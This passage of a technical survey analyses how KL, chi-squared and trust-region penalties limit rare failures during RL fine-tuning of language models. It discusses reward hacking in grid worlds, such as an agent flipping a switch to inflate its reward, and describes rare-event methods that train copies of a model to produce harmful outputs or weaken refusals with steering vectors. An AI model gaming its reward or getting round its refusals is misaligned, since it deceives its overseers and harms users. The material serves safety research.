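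These results are a weaker test of Theorem 5.1 than they seem. Laidlaw and colleagues picked each method's best weight using the true reward, which a developer would not have. In traffic, glucose and the tomato world, the best weight for chi-squared on occupancy was a fifth of σ̃. The theorem recommends a weight that low only when the correlation is about 0.98. In glucose, a weight of σ̃, the most cautious the theorem could recommend, gave −113, far worse than the reference policy. Fully optimising the objective at that weight could not produce a policy worse than the reference, so either the training or the penalty estimate must have gone wrong.

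### Whether a suitable penalty weight exists

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies for each of four grid worlds: a safe reference policy where the exploit was unavailable, an exploiting policy on the observed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They then calculated whether any weight λ on an occupancy penalty would rank the intended policy above the other two.

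Write J for a policy's observed reward and D for its distance from the reference. The intended policy beats the reference only if

λ < (J_intended − J_reference) / D_intended

and, when the exploiting policy is further away, beats that one only if

λ > (J_exploit − J_intended) / (D_exploit − D_intended)

Suppose the reference has a reward of 1, the intended policy 3 and the exploit 10, and that the intended policy is at distance 2 from the reference and the exploit at distance 4. After the distance penalty, the intended policy scores higher than the reference only if λ is below 1, and higher than the exploit only if λ is above 3.5, so no value of λ makes it the best of the three.

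The table shows the share of ten training seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The policies in the first two rows choose actions with probabilities that increase with their estimated value, and those in the last two take the best action except for 5% random moves.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
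| Graded, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, which are worth 1 per step. But it can flip a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. A penalty strong enough to cancel the gain from flipping the switch also rules out the intended policy.

This objection is serious if the penalty is meant to improve a policy, but weaker if it is meant to keep the policy safe. A strong enough penalty would still favour the reference policy over the exploit. The test considered only three policies, and training might also find an intermediate one that is safe and somewhat better than the reference. The reference policy's quality matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded in their version of the tomato world with a reference that they had trained on the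 true reward and then made slightly random, so the policy they wanted was already close to the reference.

Opryshko and colleagues propose dropping the distance altogether. Whenever their agent receives a surprising reward, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that scores lower under its current estimate of reward. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It still relies on a trusted starting point, in this case early data free of exploits. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when they also supplied a model of the environment that was unaffected by the false appearance of watered tomatoes.

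### Estimating occupancy from samples

Even where a good weight exists, researchers can't read a policy's occupancy measure directly from its network, as they can its action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the fine-tuned policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator would give the exact ratio between the two occupancy measures. In the glucose task, they found that their discriminator's output matched the true ratio well.

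The chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate when it depends on rare states. Suppose the reference policy visits a dangerous state once in a million steps and the fine-tuned policy visits it in 0.5% of steps. A sample of 100,000 steps from the reference policy has roughly a 10% chance of containing that state, yet the state alone adds 0.005²/0.000001 = 25 to the divergence. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues discard the largest and smallest 1% of ratios when they estimate the divergence, and this would remove the state from the estimate. A developer who used the estimate to check the bound in Theorem 5.1 could therefore approve a policy that fails it.

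Liu and colleagues found that the original method gave the discriminator too few updates, so the trained policies still did things that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this considerably. They also prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated ratios, but this limit shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about sixteen times as many samples. The limit applies to the error averaged over the reference policy's behaviour. Missing the dangerous state above would add only 0.005 to that average, even though the estimated ratio there would be wrong by a factor of thousands.

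Liu and colleagues' discriminator detected no behaviour outside the reference policy's range in the pandemic and glucose tasks. They acknowledge that it may have missed rare events, and they leave that problem unsolved.

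## How far a rare failure's probability can rise

Overlooking a rare failure does little harm if the failure stays rare after fine-tuning. How common it can become depends on which measure of distance from the base policy the developer limits, and this part of the dispute has an exact answer.

Let p be the probability of some failure under the reference policy, and r its probability under the fine-tuned policy. Grouping responses into failures and non-failures never increases the distance between the policies, so a limit on that distance also limits the distance between (p, 1 − p) and (r, 1 − r). A little algebra then gives the largest possible r.

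### The worst case under each distance

Suppose the base policy fails with probability p and the fine-tuned policy fails with probability r. The total variation distance (TV) between the two policies is at least r − p, so r ≤ p + TV. If fine-tuning can make each response at most C times as likely as it was under the base policy, then r ≤ C · p.

For two outcomes, the chi-squared divergence is (r − p)²/p + (r − p)²/(1 − p), which simplifies to (r − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives

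r ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p))

For a KL budget of K nats, the largest r is the solution above p of

r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) = K

This equation has no closed-form solution, but the left side always increases as r rises above p, so a computer can find r numerically. Once K reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million failure, the policy can fail every time.

| KL budget (nats) | Worst case if the reference fails once in a million | Worst case if it fails once in a billion |
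|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

Making the reference policy a thousand times safer barely improves the worst case. The reason is that r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) is never below −ln 2, so the KL equation implies

r ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

and p enters only through its logarithm. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million failure becomes at most ten times as likely, a developer would need a budget of about 0.000014 nats for the whole response. The targets that Ziegler and colleagues used, 6 and 10 nats, allow failure rates of 48% and 76%.

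A chi-squared limit of 0.1 lets the probability of a one-in-a-million failure rise to only 0.03%, against 1.2% for a KL budget of 0.1. But this comparison makes chi-squared look better than it is, because the same number is a stricter limit under chi-squared than under KL. It is fairer to choose a useful change and set each limit just loose enough to permit it. A quantilizer that samples from the reference policy's top 1% of responses has a TV of 0.99 from the reference, a KL of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a largest ratio of 100. The next table shows how probable the same failure could become under limits of exactly these sizes, and under the limits needed to permit two milder quantilizers.

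| Change that the limit must permit | TV | KL | χ² | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the top half | 50% | 6.8% | 0.10% | 0.0002% |
| Sampling from the top 10% | 90% | 20% | 0.30% | 0.001% |
| Sampling from the top 1% | 99% | 38% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The quantilizer always satisfies the ratio cap, so its failure probability never exceeds the value in the last column. An arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence can fail thousands of times as often. Only the ratio cap keeps the worst case proportional to p. Under a chi-squared limit, the worst case is proportional to the square root of p, so a failure that is a thousand times rarer under the base policy has a worst-case probability only about 32 times lower.

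### A policy that reaches the KL limit

A simple policy attains the KL upper bounds exactly. It usually follows the reference policy, but with a small probability α it draws its response from the reference policy's failures. If this raises the total failure probability from p to r, each failing response becomes r/p times as likely, and every other response (1 − r)/(1 − p) times as likely. Because the ratio is constant within each group, the KL between the policies equals the KL computed from just two outcomes, failure and non-failure. With a KL budget of 1 nat and p equal to one in a million, α is about 9.5%.

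A language model could in principle do this one token at a time, by favouring each token according to how likely it is to lead to a failure. The resulting policy would also be the optimum of training under a KL penalty if the reward were 1 for failures and 0 for everything else. With a penalty coefficient β of about 0.086, the optimum would have a KL divergence of 1 nat from the base policy.

As in the heavy-tailed examples from Kwa and colleagues, a policy can raise a failure's probability from p to r with a KL from the base policy of about r · ln(r/p), which is small even when the failure starts out very rare. Raising a failure from one in a million to 1% takes 0.08 nats, and raising it from one in a billion to 1% takes 0.15.

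These figures contradict a common claim about KL penalties, which Cohen and colleagues make in their introduction: if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, "this method ensures they remain very unlikely". The claim holds only for budgets far smaller than those in their own experiment, where 10 nats made a teacher's silence much more frequent. At small budgets, KL still limits rare failures more tightly than total variation (TV) distance does, since a KL of 0.01 allows a rise to 0.16% and a TV of 0.01 allows a rise to 1%.

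A small average KL can hide prompts on which the fine-tuned policy always fails. Suppose that all failures happen on one prompt in a thousand, and that the reference policy fails on those prompts once in a thousand attempts. A fine-tuned policy that always fails on them has a KL from the reference policy of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats on those prompts. If it matches the reference policy on all other prompts, its KL averaged over all prompts is only 0.007 nats, and its overall failure rate is 0.1%.

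### Why the worst case need not happen

A KL budget limits how far a failure's probability could rise, but there is no reason to expect training to raise it unless something favours failures. By the covariance identity behind Cho and colleagues' theorem, the penalised optimum makes a failure more likely only if failing responses tend to earn more reward than others. This can happen when a heavy-tailed reward badly overrates a failure.

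In the earlier pass/fail example, where the reference policy succeeds 40% of the time, the optimum raises the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to at most 2.5 in a million. A KL budget of the same size, 0.92 nats, would by itself allow that probability to reach 8.8%, about 35,000 times as high.

On-policy training can directly reward a failure only after sampling it, and a short run will usually not sample one that occurs once in a million responses. A run that samples 10 million responses will probably include several such failures, and if they score well, training can make them more likely to be sampled again.

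Fine-tuning can also make a failure more likely without rewarding it, by rewarding a step that has to come before it. Suppose an agent issues a delete command in one run in a thousand, and one in a thousand of those commands destroys something important. If fine-tuning on disk-cleaning tasks teaches the agent to delete files in 10% of runs, and the same fraction of commands is destructive, destructive runs rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. The KL is about 0.37 nats.

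Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use this effect on purpose. To study a rare event, they train a copy of the model to produce it often, with a penalty on divergence that keeps the copy close to the original. When the event almost never appears, they suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2 Small, 128 samples from the trained copy were enough for a rough estimate, so the copy must have produced the events fairly often. Training can therefore find and amplify very rare behaviour when the reward signal leads towards it, at least in small models and for events simple enough to verify.

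### Why ordinary testing cannot settle it

Testing the fine-tuned policy can show that a failure is rare, but the rarer the failure, the more runs this takes. If the policy fails with probability r on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about ln 20 / r, or roughly 3/r. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

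Detecting a change is harder still. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a one-in-a-million failure had doubled in probability, a developer would need about 18 million runs from each policy. The reference policy's own failure probability, p, is also usually unknown. After ten thousand runs without a failure, a developer can conclude only that p is below about 0.03%. If p were 0.03%, a budget of 1 nat would allow the fine-tuned policy's failure probability to reach 18%.

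Even very rare failures matter when a model is used at scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

A modest test can bound the failure rate more tightly than many KL guarantees do. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, a KL budget of 1 nat guarantees that its rate under the fine-tuned policy is below 9.5%. Thirty clean runs of the fine-tuned policy establish the same bound with 95% confidence. Even the 0.16% bound from a budget of 0.01 nats takes only about 1,900 clean runs to match. However, the KL guarantee also covers failures nobody has thought of, whereas a test can count only the failures its judge detects.

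Developers can get some of that advantage from samples too. For each response sampled from the fine-tuned policy, they can compute how many times likelier it is than under the reference policy. If none of n responses exceeds a ratio of C, then with 95% confidence, responses above that ratio have a total probability below 3/n. A failure with probability p under the reference policy then has a probability of at most C · p + 3/n under the fine-tuned policy. With C = 100, n = 10,000 and p = one in a million, that is 0.04%, even if nobody has specified the failure. However, a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become very large. A policy that is 10 nats from its reference typically produces responses with ratios around 22,000, so the check is useful mainly for short responses or very light fine-tuning.

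Small tests can even rank two models in the wrong order. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to get around refusals. They first generated one answer per request from each model by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

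| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, the 8B Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 samples per request it answered more. A developer who compared a model before and after fine-tuning with one answer per prompt could similarly misjudge which version would answer more requests harmfully when sampled many times.

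### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Most of the methods for doing better rely on importance sampling, which draws responses from a proposal, a second model that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. If π is the model under test and q is the proposal, the estimate from n responses is

(1/n) · Σ ( π(y) / q(y) ) · 1(y is a failure)

Suppose the failure has a probability of one in a million and the proposal makes every failing response 100,000 times as likely. Out of 100 responses sampled from the proposal, about 10 will fail. Each counts as 0.00001 of a failure, so the estimate is 10 × 0.00001 / 100, or one in a million. Its typical error is about 30%, and ordinary sampling would take 11 million responses to get the same error.

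The ideal proposal distribution is the tested model conditioned on failure. Mixing a little of it into the reference policy gives the policy that reaches the KL limit. The main danger is that a real proposal rarely samples some kinds of failure. Most batches then contain none of them, so the estimate comes out too low, and the error can't be seen from the samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem in which the input is random and the model always picks its top-scoring token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each input distribution, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling,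 which searched for inputs that produced the target token, was the most accurate. The other approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding a failure. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark and found that the input searches often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the better extrapolation method's estimates were too high. The zeros are worse for a safety check, because a developer who got zero both before and after fine-tuning would conclude that nothing had changed.

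Methods for full responses have been applied to larger models, but mostly checked on less rare events. Angell and colleagues generate candidate responses by adding a vector to the tested model's activations that weakens its refusals. With 500 samples, they could estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead starts from complete responses and repeatedly alters them, favouring changes that raise a score. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never produced the event. Their own method's efficiency gains averaged over 800-fold for the rarest events in their simplest setting. But its 128-sample estimates for the rarest events had a 95th-percentile error of about a factor of 16, so a tenfold rise after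 fine-tuning could easily go unnoticed.

Liu, Didier and colleagues describe a method that needs no proposal distribution. It generates many responses in parallel. At intervals, it copies the partial responses that look likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the responses' weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. On a 33-million-parameter story model, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling at estimating the probability of a toxic ending, which was roughly one in 80,000. Estimates from single runs still varied by more than the probability itself. The method's main advantage is that its samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. When the researchers lowered the threshold for toxicity, estimates from the old samples had errors of 1% to 14%, while the errors of two proposal-based methods reached about 60%. This is useful if a developer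 discovers a kind of harm only after testing has ended.

All the estimates for full responses apply to a particular prompt, and small changes in wording can matter more than a generous KL budget. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase, with no change to the model at all. (The lowest estimates are uncertain, because the direct samples used to check them numbered only 10,000 per request.)

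Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for variation between prompts by forecasting how likely a bad behaviour is on the worst of many prompts. They estimate the behaviour's probability p for each of up to 1,000 test prompts and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one that high, fit a straight line, and extend it to as many as 90,000 prompts. When they forecast the probability that a model would give a specific harmful answer to its worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but adversarial users have a strong incentive to choose prompts that don't.

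None of these studies appears to have measured how fine-tuning changed a rare failure's probability. Jones and colleagues came closest by testing two Claude models and their base models, but they pooled the forecast errors and did not compare the failure rates. Importance sampling should make this comparison feasible. One set of responses, sampled from a proposal distribution q, can be used for both models. Weighting each failure by π₀/q estimates the rate before fine-tuning, and weighting it by π/q estimates the rate after. Because both estimates use the same failures, some of their sampling error cancels in the ratio. However, the proposal would have to draw on both models, or it could miss a kind of failure that only the fine-tuned model produces.

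## How small changes add up over tokens and training updates

The worst cases above are for a limit on how far the policy moves over the whole response. Training programs mostly limit how far it moves at one token or in one update, and there can be thousands of each.

### One long response

Suppose fine-tuning changes the policy so that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.0001 nats at each token, about the same as raising a token's probability from 50% to 50.7%. By the chain rule, the divergence over a 4,096-token response can then reach 0.41 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of a failure from one in a million to about 4%.

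Whether the probability can get that high depends on how the failure happens. If a single wrong token at any position is enough, the reference policy produces one with a probability of about one in 4 billion at each token. Raising that to one in 100,000 uses up the allowance at every token and makes the probability of failure over the whole response 4%. The limit protects better against a failure that requires many small choices in the same direction, such as a long summary whose overall slant exceeds some threshold. If the slant is normally distributed, 0.41 nats can shift its average by 0.9 standard deviations. A one-in-a-million slant then becomes about 60 times as likely, which is still rare.

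Per-token caps on the probability ratio multiply over a response. A cap of 1.001 allows a 60-fold increase over 4,096 tokens, and a cap of 1.2 allows a tenfold increase after 13 tokens. To keep a whole 4,096-token response within a factor of ten, the cap would have to be 1.00056 per token.

The direction of the KL also matters. Papers on trust regions often average it under the older policy, which generated the training samples. In that direction, a total KL of K nats allows a failure's probability to rise to about 1 − e^(−K), however rare the failure was under the older policy. For 0.41 nats, that is 34%.

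### Why the error grows with the square of the length

Trust regions were designed for a different problem, which is predicting whether an update will help. The training program has responses from the old policy, π_old, and has to estimate the expected reward J of a new policy, π. The performance difference identity gives the exact change:

J(π) − J(π_old) = Σ over t of E[ Σ over a of π(a | s_t) · A(s_t, a) ]

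The expectation is over the texts s_t that the new policy generates. The advantage A(s_t, a) is how much choosing token a changes the expected reward if the old policy generates everything after it. To prove the identity, let the new policy generate the first t tokens and the old policy generate the rest. The expected reward is J(π_old) when t = 0 and J(π) when t = T, the full length. Each increase of t by one changes the expected reward by one term of the sum.

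The program has texts only from the old policy, so its estimate ignores how changes to early tokens alter the contexts of later ones. Suppose a response fails only if both of its two tokens are harmful, and an update raises the probability of each harmful token from 0.01 to 0.05. The failure probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0025, a gain of 0.0024. The estimate adds up the effects of changing each token alone, which gives a gain of 0.0008, a third of the true gain.

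For a reward between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues bound this error as follows. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token. Changing one token's distribution moves the expected reward by at most 2ε. By token t, the distributions of the preceding text differ by at most (t − 1)ε. The error at token t is at most twice the product of these, and adding up all the tokens gives

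|error| ≤ 4ε² · (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = 2T(T − 1)ε²

If δ is the largest KL at any token, Pinsker's inequality turns this into T(T − 1)δ. This grows roughly with the square of T because it counts pairs of tokens, since a change at any token can alter the effect of a change at any later one.

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, has a matching result. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. A first error at step t then spoils all T − t + 1 remaining steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. With T = 4,096 and ε = 0.0001,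 the bound is 1,678 steps and the exact expected number is 735. If the copy recovered immediately from each error, it would spoil 0.41 steps on average.

This applies to harm that accumulates step by step. For a single all-or-nothing failure, the copy's extra risk is at most its chance of making at least one error, which is 34% here.

The quadratic bound is tight, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). But the worst case need not be hard to learn. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, watching the expert once would be enough to copy it perfectly.

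Ross and colleagues also show when the growth is only linear. If the copy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the copy's extra loss is at most uTε. Their algorithm, DAgger, meets the first condition by letting the copy act and asking the expert what it would have done in each situation. A KL penalty measured on the fine-tuned policy's own responses also covers the situations that policy reaches. But it doesn't make u small, and if no one can undo a mistake, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

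### Bounds for 4,096 tokens

With T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the classical bound on the estimate's error is 1,677, which is useless because the reward cannot exceed 1. The bound is also far looser than the distance between the policies warrants, because a total KL of 0.41 nats means that no event's probability changes by more than 45 percentage points.

Li and colleagues get tighter bounds by converting KL to total variation later in the calculation. The classical argument converts at each token and adds up the results, so the difference in the preceding text grows in proportion to t. If they add up the KL first and then apply Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most √((t − 1)δ/2), which grows with the square root of t. Summing over tokens gives

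|error| ≤ (4/3) · T^1.5 · δ

Another bound uses D, the KL of the whole response, in place of its worst possible value:

|error| ≤ 2T · √(δ · D)

This grows only in proportion to T if D stays fixed. The table gives their results at T = 4,096 for δ = 0.0001 and D = 0.01. The last column assumes the developer has also measured total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response.

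| Bound | Growth with length | From KL alone | With total variation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| KL added up before conversion | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Whole-response distance | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The best bounds are about 400 times lower than the classical bound, but they still exceed the maximum reward. They also assume that D is 0.01, although a limit of 0.0001 nats per token allows D to reach 0.41. At 0.41, the last bound in the KL column would be 52, which is worse than the one above it.

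At this length, the bounds fall below 1 only if the largest KL at any token is under 0.00000006 nats for the classical bound, 0.0000029 for the T^1.5 bound, and 0.0000015 for the linear bound with D held at 0.01. A bound below 1 shows only that the error is smaller than the whole range of the reward. Certifying an update that improves accuracy by one percentage point would require per-token limits 100 times smaller for the first two bounds and 10,000 times smaller for the linear bound, again with D held at 0.01.

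Li and colleagues' training method uses a much looser limit. It discards any response in which some token's KL exceeds a threshold, and it kept training stable on mathematics with a threshold of 0.05, which is 17,000 times the limit the T^1.5 bound requires for 4,096 tokens. Discarding a response keeps it out of the update but doesn't bring the two policies closer. A high acceptance rate is therefore evidence that the policies are close, but the guarantee still requires the limit to hold in every context they can reach. The rule also discards long responses more often. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 4,096-token response is kept 66% of the time and a 40,000-token response 2% of the time.

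### Three ways to limit token drift

Several methods from 2026 change what the trust region limits. Qi and colleagues replace PPO's limit on the sampled token's ratio with a direct limit on total variation or KL divergence at that token. To save memory, they treat all tokens other than the sampled one as a single outcome when calculating the divergence. In their test on problems that the starting model could already solve, training without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. At most 0.5% of the updates caused the collapse, by making a token from a low-scoring response much less likely. Blocking reductions of more than 50 percentage points was enough to keep training stable.

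Qi and colleagues object to ratio limits because these limits slow the growth of rare tokens. Their model learned faster when they lifted the limit for tokens with a probability below 10%. But rare failures are also made up of low-probability tokens. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a token's probability rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold increase that a ratio limit would at least discourage.

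*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit depend on a token's position. Early tokens get stricter limits because more text follows them. The method also caps the weighted average distance over all tokens so far, so if early tokens drift, later ones have less room to drift. With a uniform limit of ε per token and a cap of b on the running average, the bound on the error becomes 2T(T − 1)εb, which still grows with T². For ε = 0.005 and b = 0.001, the bound at 4,096 tokens falls from 839 to 168.

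This weighting suits the training estimate, because a change at the last token does little damage to it, but it is less suited to safety. A limit based on how much text remains is loosest at the end of an agent's run, when the last command could still delete a database.

In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues estimate how far the policy has moved at each token since it generated a response, and leave the whole response out of the update if the average is above a threshold. They recommend a default of 0.05 nats and used 0.001 to 0.01 in their experiments. A long run with this screening was still improving after 4,000 updates, when a run without it had levelled off. A run that screened individual tokens instead collapsed near update 1,200. But because the threshold limits the average, a 4,096-token response can pass a threshold of 0.005 with a total drift of about 20 nats, which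 allows practically any failure.

These methods are meant to stabilize training and raise scores, and they do. Each measures distance from whichever recent version of the model generated the samples, not from a vetted policy.

### Thousands of small updates

A trust region moves with the policy, so each update can be tiny while the total change is large. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which gives a bound after n updates:

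TV(π_n, π₀) ≤ TV(π₁, π₀) + TV(π₂, π₁) + … + TV(π_n, π_{n−1})

If each update moves the policy by at most 0.0025, the bound reaches 1 after 400 updates and is uninformative from then on. KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a developer cannot bound the total by adding up the KLs of the updates, as the next example shows.

Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a one-in-a-million failure by e^0.01, an increase of about 1%, and leaves the relative probabilities of other responses unchanged. This happens if training resets the reference after every update, failures earn 0.01β more reward than other responses, and each update reaches its optimum.

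| Updates | Failure probability | KL from the original policy (nats) | Sum of the updates' KLs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0000007 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 | 77% | 10.0 | 0.004 |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 0.005 |

No single update moves the policy by more than 0.0000125 nats over a whole response, and the 2,000 updates add up to 0.005 nats. After the last update, the policy nearly always fails. If the reference policy had stayed fixed, the same penalty would have kept the failure rate at 1.01 in a million.

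The odds of failure rise this fast because every update moves them in the same direction. If each update raised or lowered the odds by 1% at random, 2,000 updates would typically change them by a factor of about 1.6. The danger therefore comes mainly from training that consistently rewards failure, or something that leads to it. The first rows of the table also assume that training can reinforce a failure it would hardly ever sample. In a real run, the odds might start rising much later or not at all.

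PPO's ratio limits have the same weakness. Suppose the limit lets a token become at most 1.28 times as likely in each round, after which the program draws fresh samples and measures from the new policy. A token that starts with a probability of one in a million can pass 50% after 54 rounds. Real runs last much longer. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model for 6,000 updates without a reference model, and its average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Their screening compared the policy with versions about four updates old, so it could not have shown how far the model had moved from its starting point.

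For the sum bound to guarantee that no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point over 6,000 updates, each update would have to stay below 0.0000017 in total variation. It is much easier to keep a copy of the original policy and measure the distance from it directly.

### Which recipes keep the original reference

Many published recipes no longer include such a measurement in training. The best-known is *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training a 32B Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics. It drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". It also raises PPO's upper ratio limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase faster. The recipe raised AIME accuracy from near zero to 50%, but the published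 breakdown of that gain lists other changes but not the removal of the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting the penalty, as do the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes that Lambert described.

How much safety is lost by removing the KL penalty depends on the starting model. DAPO starts from a base model that nobody had trained to be safe, so there was little vetted behaviour to preserve. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* makes a similar distinction about performance, arguing that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models and that keeping it helped in NVIDIA's own training because the starting model could already reason well.

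But they kept the divergence penalty very weak. With their coefficient of 0.0001, one extra correct answer roughly offsets 10,000 nats of divergence. They also moved the reference several times over eight successive runs, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. After the first run became unstable, they reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. The reset also restarted the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes, so the new reference may not fully explain the recovery.

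*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy with weakening the penalty. In the i-th stage of training, one version replaced the reference with the latest policy, and another kept the original reference but divided β by i. The two versions have the same optimum if every earlier stage reached its optimum. Weakening the penalty worked better than leaving it fixed, but resets worked better still. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had proved accurate in the previous stage. That is a good reason to stay close to a recent policy, but the recent policy may not have been vetted. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces sudden resets with a moving-average anchor, which follows the policy gradually.

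Other training recipes keep the original reference policy, usually to preserve ability or fluency. RLHF still typically includes a penalty for moving away from the reference, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, uses this penalty to prevent garbled language, drifting formats and outputs that exploit the reward. *EXPO* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the model's competence and can relax it most on the hardest problems.

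*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the fine-tuned policy with a frozen reference policy only on correct answers. Its penalty averages under the reference policy, so it penalises the loss of solution methods that the original model used. The fine-tuned policy can change its wrong answers without penalty. If a coding agent's harmful runs all fail their tests, this penalty would not detect an increase in them.

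Even a recipe that includes a KL term may not penalise KL properly. Training uses the gradient of the penalty to decide how to change the weights, and a good estimate of the KL does not necessarily have the right gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with β = 0.1 and compared several ways of adding the penalty. One common method adds the estimator that is never negative directly to the training loss. This gives a biased gradient, and it did worse than every unbiased version on both mathematics and other tasks. The formula in *Scaling Up RL* has this form. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also warns that differentiating the log-ratio on a fixed set of sampled tokens does not generally give the gradient of the KL.

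A developer using a weak penalty would have to test safety again after training, because the penalty leaves the policy free to move a long way from the reference. *Euston* (2026) describes training an 8B model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, with a fixed reference and a penalty coefficient of 0.001. Its developers call this value low and say it makes their check of the model's general abilities essential, for the same reason.

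## Policies that run without end: recovery, mixing time and irreversible failure

A response usually ends within a few thousand tokens, so a developer can set a KL budget for the whole response. An agent that maintains a server may run for years, and even a small constant divergence per step will eventually exceed any fixed budget. Error bounds that grow with the square of the length also become too loose to be useful over such long runs. The safety of such an agent depends largely on how quickly it recovers from bad situations.

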